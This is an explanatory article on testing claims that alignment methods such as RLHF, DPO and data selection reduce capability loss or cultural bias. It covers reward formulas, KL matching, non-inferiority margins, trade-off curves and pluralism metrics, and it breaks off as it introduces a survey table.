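# How to test claims that an alignment method reduces capability loss or cultural bias

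## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, that completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continues with fragments about executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Alignment training is the further training that teaches such a model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

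Researchers have proposed many alternatives to RLHF, and they often claim either that the new method preserves more of the model's existing capabilities or that the resulting model treats people of different cultures more evenly. Both claims are about things that can be measured, but they are easy to make on weak evidence.

### RLHF in three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described the version that became the template. They started from the company's GPT-3 model and called the result InstructGPT.

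In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts.

The second step builds a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into pairs with a label for the better answer, and such pairs are known as preference data. The researchers then trained a separate model to give each answer a score, so that preferred answers score higher. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

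P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, and equal scores mean a coin toss.

In the third step the model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score well. It does not chase the score alone. The quantity it tries to maximize is

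r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the model from step one gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets its price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why it matters. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

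RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it alongside instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so a result about RLHF covers only part of the pipeline behind a commercial model.

### What the alternatives change

The PPO version of RLHF needs a lot of memory because it must hold four models at once: the model in training, a frozen copy used to penalize drift, the reward model, and a value model that helps steady the learning (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

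Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs only the first two. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward r, the probabilities that maximize the penalized score above have an exact form,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very costly to estimate. But one can rearrange the formula to express the reward through the probabilities: r = β · log(π*/π₀) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so when this expression goes into it, Z(x) cancels. That leaves a training loss with no reward model in it:

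loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The drift penalty remains but, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it is now part of the loss, through the reference model π₀.

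Wang and colleagues sort the many variants of DPO by whether they change the source of the answers, the form of the reward, the limit on drift, or the separation between preference training and imitation of demonstrations. Iterative variants collect new answers from the model as it trains.

Training from written principles changes where the labels come from. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles, had a model use them to criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. The method kept human labels for helpfulness, the reward model and reinforcement learning. The team at Anthropic admitted that they picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. This matters for any cultural claim because human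 judgement still shapes the harmlessness labels, through a short list of principles instead of many individual labels. A later variant, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), trains a separate preference model for each moral principle.

Methods that represent several groups address a different problem, which is that an ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their scores reflected the judgments of contractors who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

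Training on pooled labels can nearly eliminate the answer that a minority of labelers prefers. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and the model initially gives both answers equal probability. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of log(7/3), or about 0.85, and the exact solution above then gives odds of A over B equal to (7/3) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as the labelers' split. With β at 0.1, a setting that Rafailov and colleagues included in their experiments, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. In theory, switching to DPO on the same pooled labels doesn't fix this, because DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

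Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can take on the preferences of a particular group, or that a group can easily adapt. They also raised the idea of giving more weight to labelers from a minority when a text affects that minority. Under either approach, someone still has to decide which groups count.

These changes are separable. A developer could run DPO on labels that come from written principles, or on separate labels from each of five countries. When a method changes both the labels and the algorithm and outperforms RLHF, that result alone doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

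### Capability loss

Capability loss, which many papers call the alignment tax, is the drop in a model's abilities from before alignment training to after it. It can be judged only alongside the alignment gain, the improvement in the behaviour that the training targeted, because a method that barely changes a model will do it little damage.

The InstructGPT paper contains the classic early report of capability loss from alignment. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, though both had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). But after plain RLHF, performance fell below GPT-3's on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation.

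Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining data back in during the third step by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. The capability losses shrank on every dataset, and HellaSwag even rose above GPT-3's level, while DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below it. They also tried the more obvious fix, a larger penalty on drift, but it lowered reward considerably and never fully restored DROP or SQuAD. A drift penalty therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities. "RLHF" can also mean two different baselines, with or without the pretraining mix, and the one without it will be easier for a new method to beat.

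Anthropic's researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF to models of many sizes and averaged their scores over seven tests of knowledge and language. The small models' scores fell, sometimes severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no worked examples, except on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, and scored about the same as before when it included a few. The paper warns that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

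HellaSwag scores fell after plain RLHF in OpenAI's work but rose for the larger models in Anthropic's. The difference cannot be attributed to model size alone, because the two teams started from different models and OpenAI's method included a demonstration stage that Anthropic's lacked.

Neither paper can show how much capability a current model would lose under a new method, because the models date from 2022 or earlier and the tests are dated too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, an exam-style test that was one of Anthropic's seven.

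### Cultural bias

Cultural bias is a systematic difference in how well a model knows, represents or serves people of different cultures. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

For the study, *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" People from 16 countries and regions answered them, typically five per question. A model's short answer counted as correct if it matched one that local people gave. The two percentages are averages over 16 models.

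They also compare two things at once, country and language. The US questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, a low-resource language (one with little digital text available for training). A newer paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), helps separate the two effects. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 80.2% on the original questions for the United States, 35.4% for Ethiopia in Amharic and 42.2% for Ethiopia in English. For this model, asking in English closes about 7 points of the 45-point gap and leaves 38.

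Some of the remaining difference could come from the marking, which looks for matching words. When one team in the same exercise had people regrade its Persian answers, the system scored 18 points higher than it had under automatic matching. But explaining 38 points would take a great deal of mismarking, and the Ethiopian answers in question were in English.

BLEnD measures knowledge, which is only one part of the definition. A model could correctly answer questions about what Ethiopian families eat at a holiday and still default to Thanksgiving when a user mentions a holiday without naming a country. The 79% and 12% also come from finished models, so they can't show whether RLHF widened the gap or DPO would narrow it. Testing that would require scores from before and after each kind of training.

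### The evidence a methods paper usually offers

The evidence for these claims usually consists of two kinds of numbers. The first is benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models' results can be compared. A typical table has a row for each training method, a column for each benchmark and an average at the end.

The second is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with 50% meaning a tie. Human judges are slow and cost money, so the judge is often another language model, called a model judge (or LLM-as-a-judge in papers). In an early example, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of online forum posts with summaries people had written. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with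 PPO. They also checked GPT-4 against human raters by comparing the two methods directly. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 54% or 47% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions.

Now take an invented but ordinary case. A new method averages 64.0 over six English benchmarks, RLHF averages 62.8, and a model judge gives the new method a 58% win rate. The abstract announces that the method preserves capabilities and reduces cultural bias. That could mislead in a good many places:

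- "Preserves capabilities" and "reduces cultural bias" can each mean several things, and the numbers may bear on only one of them.
- If the table has no row for the starting model, the checkpoint from which both methods began, it ranks the methods without showing any loss at all.
- The RLHF row may come from a different starting model, less data or a run that nobody tuned, a problem that controlled comparisons of DPO variants try to remove.
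- The six benchmarks may miss the ability that suffered. A table without reading comprehension or translation would have missed most of InstructGPT's losses.
- Six English benchmarks cannot reveal a loss in Amharic.
- A cultural test may give a different verdict when someone rewords its questions.
- An average over countries can rise while the score for one of them falls.
- The judge may reward length or style over substance, and human raters from one country may share its blind spots.
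- The test questions may have been in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect this behind some near-perfect scores on the original BLEnD questions.
- A lead of 1.2 points may be luck. Training involves random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and the same method with another seed could land on the other side of RLHF.

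## State the capability claim so that a result could refute it

"Our method preserves capabilities" is hard to prove wrong. It leaves open which model lost what, and how large a loss would count. A version that a result could refute has blanks for all of that:

> Starting from [checkpoint], the method and [baseline] both reach an alignment gain of [G] on [alignment test]. At that gain, the method loses at least [d] fewer points than the baseline on [ability tests], and it loses no more than [m] points.

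The last number, m, is the non-inferiority margin. It is the largest loss that still counts as negligible, and it is fixed in advance. It applies to the claim that a method preserves capabilities, whereas d applies to the claim that a method reduces capability loss. For example, a method that lowers scores by 10 points where RLHF lowers them by 15 reduces capability loss but does not preserve capabilities.

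Whether a method appears to reduce capability can depend heavily on which checkpoint it is compared with. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 15.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while the version already trained as an assistant scores 85.3. If a new method cut the assistant's score to 60, a paper that used the pretrained model as its baseline could report an improvement of 44 points.

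### Subtracting two losses

The reduction in capability loss is

reduction = (start − baseline) − (start − method)

where each word stands for a model's score on the ability tests. The starting score cancels out, which leaves the method's score minus the baseline's.

In the invented table, the new method averages 64.0 and RLHF averages 62.8, a difference of 1.2 points whatever the starting model scored. If the starting model scored 66, RLHF lost 3.2 points and the new method lost 2.0, so the claim of a reduced loss makes sense. If it scored 62, RLHF gained 0.8 points and the new method gained 2.0, so there was no loss to reduce. A paper should therefore report each method's change from the starting model as well as the difference between the two changes.

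### Gentler training loses less

The learning rate sets the size of each training update. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note that at a learning rate of zero, the limiting case of gentle training, a model neither learns nor forgets anything.

Their experiments show how badly training settings can distort a comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools by imitating example answers, and varied the learning rate and the number of examples per update. One gentle setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than a more aggressive one, but 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier abilities. Both runs used the same method, so someone who labelled the aggressive run "baseline" and the gentle one "ours" could have published a 9-point reduction in capability loss that came entirely from the settings.

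Something like this may have happened in a real debate. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported that imitation training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers. Joshi and colleagues retested that paper's worst case for imitation, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU questions, and found an imitation setting that matched the reinforcement learning run on MMLU and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. They also compared imitation with self-distillation, which trains on the model's own answers, and found that self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings. That advantage is real but narrower than "forgets less". These experiments taught skills rather than preferences, but the same problem arises whenever two methods change a model by different amounts.

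The remedy is to compare whole trade-off curves:

1. Train each method at several settings, varying for example the learning rate or the drift penalty β.
2. Plot every run, with alignment gain on one axis and capability loss on the other.
3. For each method, drop any run that another of its runs beats on both. The remaining runs trace the method's curve, which papers call a Pareto frontier.
4. Choose a gain that both methods reach, and read off the two losses there.

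If the curves cross, the new method is better only over part of the range, and the claim has to be limited to that part. If the curves have no level of gain in common, the runs can't test the claim. Checkpoints saved during a single run supply extra points without more training runs. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plotted six checkpoints from each run, although its "tax" is unwanted change in a model's values, not lost ability.

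A curve depends on which training settings were tried. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models and still found that imitation had the worse curve on all three of their language tasks. Given the results of Joshi and colleagues, a reader would want to check that the sweep included enough gentle settings. Gentle settings also require more training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that, once the learning rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result.

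When measuring a full curve is impractical, researchers can instead choose each method's settings by the same rule. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing the setting with the largest gain among those whose loss stays within a fixed tolerance. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* applied a rule of this kind, capping the loss in each of three abilities at about 5 points. The paper introduces DiSC, a method for teaching a model facts from documents. On Qwen-2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning at its highest-scoring learning rate raised the score on new facts by 25.4 points and lowered the mathematics score by the same amount. Under the cap, plain fine-tuning gained 20.8 points on new facts and lost 4.6 in mathematics, while DiSC gained 28.7 and lost 5.5.

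DiSC still has an advantage, but the claim changes with the baseline. It seems to preserve 20 points of mathematics compared with the careless baseline but preserves none compared with the capped one, where its real advantage is about 8 more points of new knowledge.

### Matching on distance from the starting model

Many papers compare methods at an equal distance from the starting model instead of at an equal gain. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

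KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over answers y that the trained model π writes

The KL divergence is the average value of the drift term in RLHF's objective, before β multiplies it. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. In the earlier example, where labelers split 70 to 30 between two answers, the KL after training is 0.08 when β is 1 and 0.69 when β is 0.1.

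Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain the appeal: researchers treat KL as a stand-in for how much of the original model's ability survives. They also worked out the most reward that any method could gain at a given KL. The argument starts from the exact solution π* of the RLHF objective, for which

log(π*/π₀) = r/β − log Z

Average both sides over answers from π*, then over answers from π₀, and subtract. The log Z terms cancel, and the gain in average reward comes out as

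gain = β · [ KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*) ]

This gives a ceiling for judging real methods. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the ceiling. Two related reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it at every KL divergence the team tested.

Still, equal KL is a poor substitute for equal gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak than best-of-N on the reward used as ground truth, so which method looks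 better depends on what the comparison holds equal.

KL also doesn't reliably predict capability loss. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. They measured it in the reverse direction, KL(π₀‖π), on the new task. But in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, larger KL went with more forgetting for models trained on news articles. For models trained on biomedical text, it went with less forgetting in three of four comparisons. Each of these correlations comes from only six runs, so they don't overturn the earlier result, but they are reason enough to measure abilities directly.

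Plots of reward against KL can mislead in two ways. First, the KL values may not be comparable. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, achieves higher reward at lower KL than competing methods. However, the KL plotted for DAR is a blend that includes a second reference point besides the starting model, so the curves do not share a scale. Second, the reward may not track true performance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that true performance can level off or fall as KL grows, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Alignment gain therefore needs a measure other than the reward model used in training.

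### What a method adds to training on less data

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it includes the control that most papers leave out. Its method, BALIGN, selects a small part of the preference data for DPO. It favours pairs whose two answers are similar in length and about equally probable under the starting model, and pairs whose wording differs from that of general ability tests.

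The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the data were 43,835 preference pairs about helpfulness. Capability loss is the drop in average score across five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Alignment gain is the increase in the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. This measures how well the model ranks answers, which is not quite the same as how well it writes them.

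| Training data | Pairs | Capability loss | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 43,835 | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Random 5% | about 2,190 | 2.09 | 3.16 |
| BALIGN's 5% | about 2,190 | 0.86 | 4.61 |

Compared with training on all the pairs, BALIGN reduces capability loss by 4.49 points and gains more alignment. But training on randomly chosen pairs reduces the loss by 3.26 points, nearly three quarters as much, though it gains 0.60 points less alignment. With three passes through the data and 128 pairs per update, the full run makes about 1,030 updates and the random one about 50. Much of BALIGN's reduction could therefore come from training less.

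Measured against the random row, BALIGN itself contributes 1.23 points less loss and 1.45 points more gain. The 1.23-point difference is fragile because about 1.10 points of it come from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, on which the BALIGN model solved nine more than the random one. The BALIGN model did 1.7 points worse on IFEval, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds.

There is better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. BALIGN also lost less and gained more than random selection in the other three comparisons, which covered harmlessness data and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Llama on harmlessness, though, the losses differed by only 0.15 points (0.93 against 1.08), and the benefit was a larger gain (10.82 against 7.00).

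The most convincing result comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who divided the data into five equal parts by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer over the other. Training on the part with the most lopsided pairs led to a loss of 3.48 points and a gain of 1.75, while training on the most balanced part led to a loss of 0.08 and a gain of 3.33. The parts were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

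Selective DPO, a rival selection method, lost 5.18 points and gained 5.64 with the same 5% budget. Both figures are larger than BALIGN's, so only curves of gain against loss can rank the two methods. Kim and colleagues drew such curves by varying β from 0.01 to 0.5, and BALIGN did better. But changing β is only one way to make training gentler, so it would be useful to train on the full dataset again with a lower learning rate, or to stop training after 50 updates.

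These results support roughly this claim: in a single run starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on BALIGN's 5% of the helpfulness pairs loses about 1 point less than DPO on a random 5%, and gains at least as much alignment. That difference is much smaller than 4.49 points, and a run with another seed could refute the claim.

### Fix the margin before the run

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. On questions that matched those documents, the pretrained model chose a misaligned action 9% of the time, down from 45%. The team then gave the models the usual assistant training and ran seven ability tests. The average score fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents had been present throughout, and to 0.47 in two variants that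 added them late. The team described this drop as a minimal safety tax.

Some large drops do not show in the average. In the model with documents throughout, the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 0.85 to 0.74, and the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, fell from 0.66 to 0.55. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing scores 0.50, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 16 points to 5.

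Tice and colleagues give several reasons for their interpretation. The developers of the underlying web text had tuned it heavily for four of the seven tests, so adding text not chosen for those tests could be expected to lower the scores. The new documents also changed the order of the training data, which may itself affect the results. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, too long to repeat with other random seeds. They also describe the drops in score as "far from catastrophic" and too small to explain the change in alignment.

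The last point is fair, since a few points of ability would hardly explain a drop from 45% to 9%. The others give reasons why scores might fall, but they don't show that the fall is small. The first could be tested, because the team also trained a model with the same share of documents about *misaligned* AI. Its scores could show the effect of adding any text, but the capability table omits them. Without repeated seeds, the true loss could as easily be larger than 4 points as smaller.

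Whether the method passes depends on the margin:

- With a margin of 5 points on the average, all three variants pass.
- With 3 points on the average, the two late variants pass and the other fails.
- With 5 points on any single test, all three fail, because both late variants fell 6 points on MMLU.

Each of these margins is defensible, so someone who has already seen the scores can pick the one that gives the answer they want. The field has no shared standard that would settle the choice. Kim and colleagues, for example, treat a 5.35-point fall as catastrophic forgetting that needs fixing. So researchers have to record a margin for the average and for each test before training starts, and justify it by how people will use the model. A developer might well accept a 4-point loss of general ability in exchange for much safer behaviour, but saying that the trade is worthwhile is different from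 claiming "no meaningful loss". To support a claim of no meaningful loss, the whole range of uncertainty around the measured loss has to be under the margin, not just the measured loss itself.

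## State the cultural claim: default behaviour, steerability or distribution matching

"Our method reduces cultural bias" is as vague a claim as "our method preserves capabilities", because very different results can be taken as evidence for it. Suppose 60% of people in a country prefer policy A and 40% prefer B, and a model always picks A when asked to choose one. When asked to argue for B, it makes a case that B's supporters accept as their own. In a long answer, it sets out both positions.

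The model never picks B, so it fails a test of whether its answers match the population's. But it passes tests of whether it can take either side on request and whether its long answers cover the views people hold. A paper could call the model pluralistic or not, depending on which of the three results it reports.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three targets in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Steerable pluralism, or steerability, is how faithfully a model adopts a stated culture, group or viewpoint. Distributional pluralism, or distribution matching, is how closely the frequencies of its answers match those of a stated population. Overton pluralism, or viewpoint coverage, is the share of the reasonable views on a question that one answer presents. Cultural claims need a fourth target, default behaviour, which is what a model does when the prompt names no culture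 or viewpoint.

### Default behaviour

A model that assumes Thanksgiving when a user mentions a holiday could still give excellent answers to users who name Ethiopia. Training that improved only those answers would leave everyone else with the same answer as before, so a steerability score can't replace a test of default behaviour.

Distribution matching can't be applied directly to a default, because it needs a stated population and a default has none. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whose distribution a general-purpose assistant should match. A practical workaround is to measure the default's distance from several populations and compare the results. Suppose people in a second country split 30/70 between A and B. The invented model, which always picks A, is 0.4 from the first country and 0.7 from the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 explained below. A new method that lowered its share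 of A to 45% would put it 0.15 from both.

A paper should report the distance between the model's answers and each country's answers, as well as the gap between those distances. A model that always gave an answer nobody in either country chooses would have no gap but would be at the maximum distance from both countries.

Models' default answers also tend to vary less than people's answers do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) sampled models' answers repeatedly in scenarios with two possible actions. Even where people split about evenly, a model's answers usually agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. Someone choosing between two jobs wants advice, and varying the answer at random to match how people split would not serve them better. Consistency becomes evidence of cultural bias if the model regularly chooses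 the action that a particular culture favours. Showing this requires data from more than one culture.

### Steerability

When the target is a group with known answers, the basic measure is

movement = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

Here H is the distribution of the group's answers, P₀ is the model's default distribution, P₁ is its distribution when prompted to answer as that group, and D is a measure of distance. A positive result means steering brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

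In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a model's answers can change a lot without becoming more faithful to the population they are meant to represent. For example, suppose a country splits evenly between A and B, and the model picks A 60% of the time by default. When the prompt names the country, the model picks B every time. Its share of B has risen by 60 points, but its distance from the population has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, so its movement towards the population is −0.4.

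A model can move closer to a country's distribution of answers and still stereotype it. In the country where 30% prefer A and 70% prefer B, a model that switches from always choosing A to always choosing B moves 0.4 closer, from a distance of 0.7 to 0.3, but its answers now imply that nobody there prefers A. Any table that reports the movement should therefore also report the remaining distance.

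Wu and Bodhwani recommend two further checks. The improvement should persist when the instruction is reworded, and naming a group should barely change the answers to questions on which groups agree. If those answers do change, the model's output shows a difference that the groups don't have. When the target is a viewpoint instead of a population, there are no frequencies to match, so one suitable test is to have people who hold the view judge whether the model has stated it properly.

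### Distribution matching

Two common measures of distance between distributions P and Q are total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For the 60/40 population and the model that always picks A, it is ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

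Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when the model never gives an answer that some people choose. In the same example, it is 0.16 with natural logarithms and 0.24 with base-2 logarithms. Some papers instead report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.40 or 0.49. Because the same result can produce any of these four numbers, a paper has to specify both the measure and the logarithm base.

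A model's answers can be close to the human distribution and still omit a minority's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a model gives them with frequencies of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. The total variation is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same total variation and keeps all three answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence separates the two models (0.040 for the first and 0.007 for the second, with natural logarithms), but 0.040 still looks like a near-perfect match. It is safer to also list every answer that a meaningful share of people chose and the model never gives. A model can also match a whole country well while making errors about its subgroups that cancel out.

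Researchers can obtain the model's distribution by reading off the probabilities of the option letters, sampling many answers, or having the model estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these are different measurements.

Matching a population is not always the right aim. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that matches people's opinions will repeat harmful ones as often as people hold them. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives an example from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs in which respondents rate whether a man is justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. A model that Ziaei had fine-tuned on other questions from the survey answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents in 11 countries, and GPT-4o showed the same lack of variation. Answering 1 every time is a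 failure if the aim is to simulate Kenyan opinion, but it is surely what most developers would want an assistant to do by default.

When the aim is distribution matching, training can help. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on 1,506 American survey questions. The training target was the percentage of respondents who chose each option. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the respondents' answers, which takes into account how far apart the options lie on the answer scale. The distance averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions that the model had not seen. Adjusting only the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced it to 0.17.

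Jo trained on one topic at a time, and the match also improved on other topics in all but one pairing of training and test topics. The gains were largest when the two topics were related, such as when training on COVID and testing on trust in institutions.

Other abilities changed in unexpected ways. Scores on the MMLU exam fell on nearly all of the 15 topics Jo plotted. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised MMLU scores but damaged creative writing. About a third of the model's short stories broke off early, and its jokes regularly stopped before the punchline. A distribution-matching method can evidently cause capability loss itself. The survey respondents were all American, so the results don't show whether this kind of training would carry over from one country to another.

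### Viewpoint coverage

Let H be the set of views that people hold on a question and M the set that an answer presents. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where |·| counts the views in a set. If people hold four views, and an answer presents three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 0.75 and its validity 0.6. Without the second number, a model could raise its score by listing every position it can think up.

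The hard part is finding H. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark that derives the views from its participants. The 1,208 participants were representative of the US population, and each took three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other contested subjects. For each question, they wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answers was at least 4.

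The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, and the eight models' pooled coverage would score 0.687.

These scores count every viewpoint equally, however few people hold it. For instance, participants' opinions on gun control formed six groups. An answer that satisfied only the largest group (61% of participants) and one small group (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each group by its size would give 0.66. This choice alone can make a model look much better or worse, so a paper should report both scores.

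OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity, and all its participants were English speakers in the United States. A high score would mean that an answer represents the range of American opinion, which is not enough to support a claim about cultures. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers can also train a model for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start with a list of reference views for each question. A separate model compares the views in an answer with the list and pairs each with at most one reference view. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for avoiding near-duplicates among its own views, and a little for correct formatting. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding duplicates, answers kept getting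 longer during training, but their match with the reference views hardly changed.

| Model | Test from the same dataset (score out of 100) | Adapted OvertonBench (score out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model beats its untrained version on both tests. It beats GPT-5.4 only on the test that comes from its own training dataset, so that lead may not carry over to other questions. A language model wrote the reference views and people later reviewed them, so high coverage means agreement with a model's description of what people think.

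A model judge, not people, produced the OvertonBench scores in the table. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested a similar judge and found that its ranking of models agreed well with the human ranking (a correlation of 0.88). But it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, which moved that model from seventh place to second. Given an error of that size, the 0.013 gap between GPT-5.4 and the trained Qwen model is little evidence of a real difference, and the 0.091 gap between the two Qwen models is only suggestive.

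### Which claims have been studied

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026. Only 29 both had a clear target and tested it against data from an identifiable group of people. Some of these 29 appear more than once in the table, making 38 entries.

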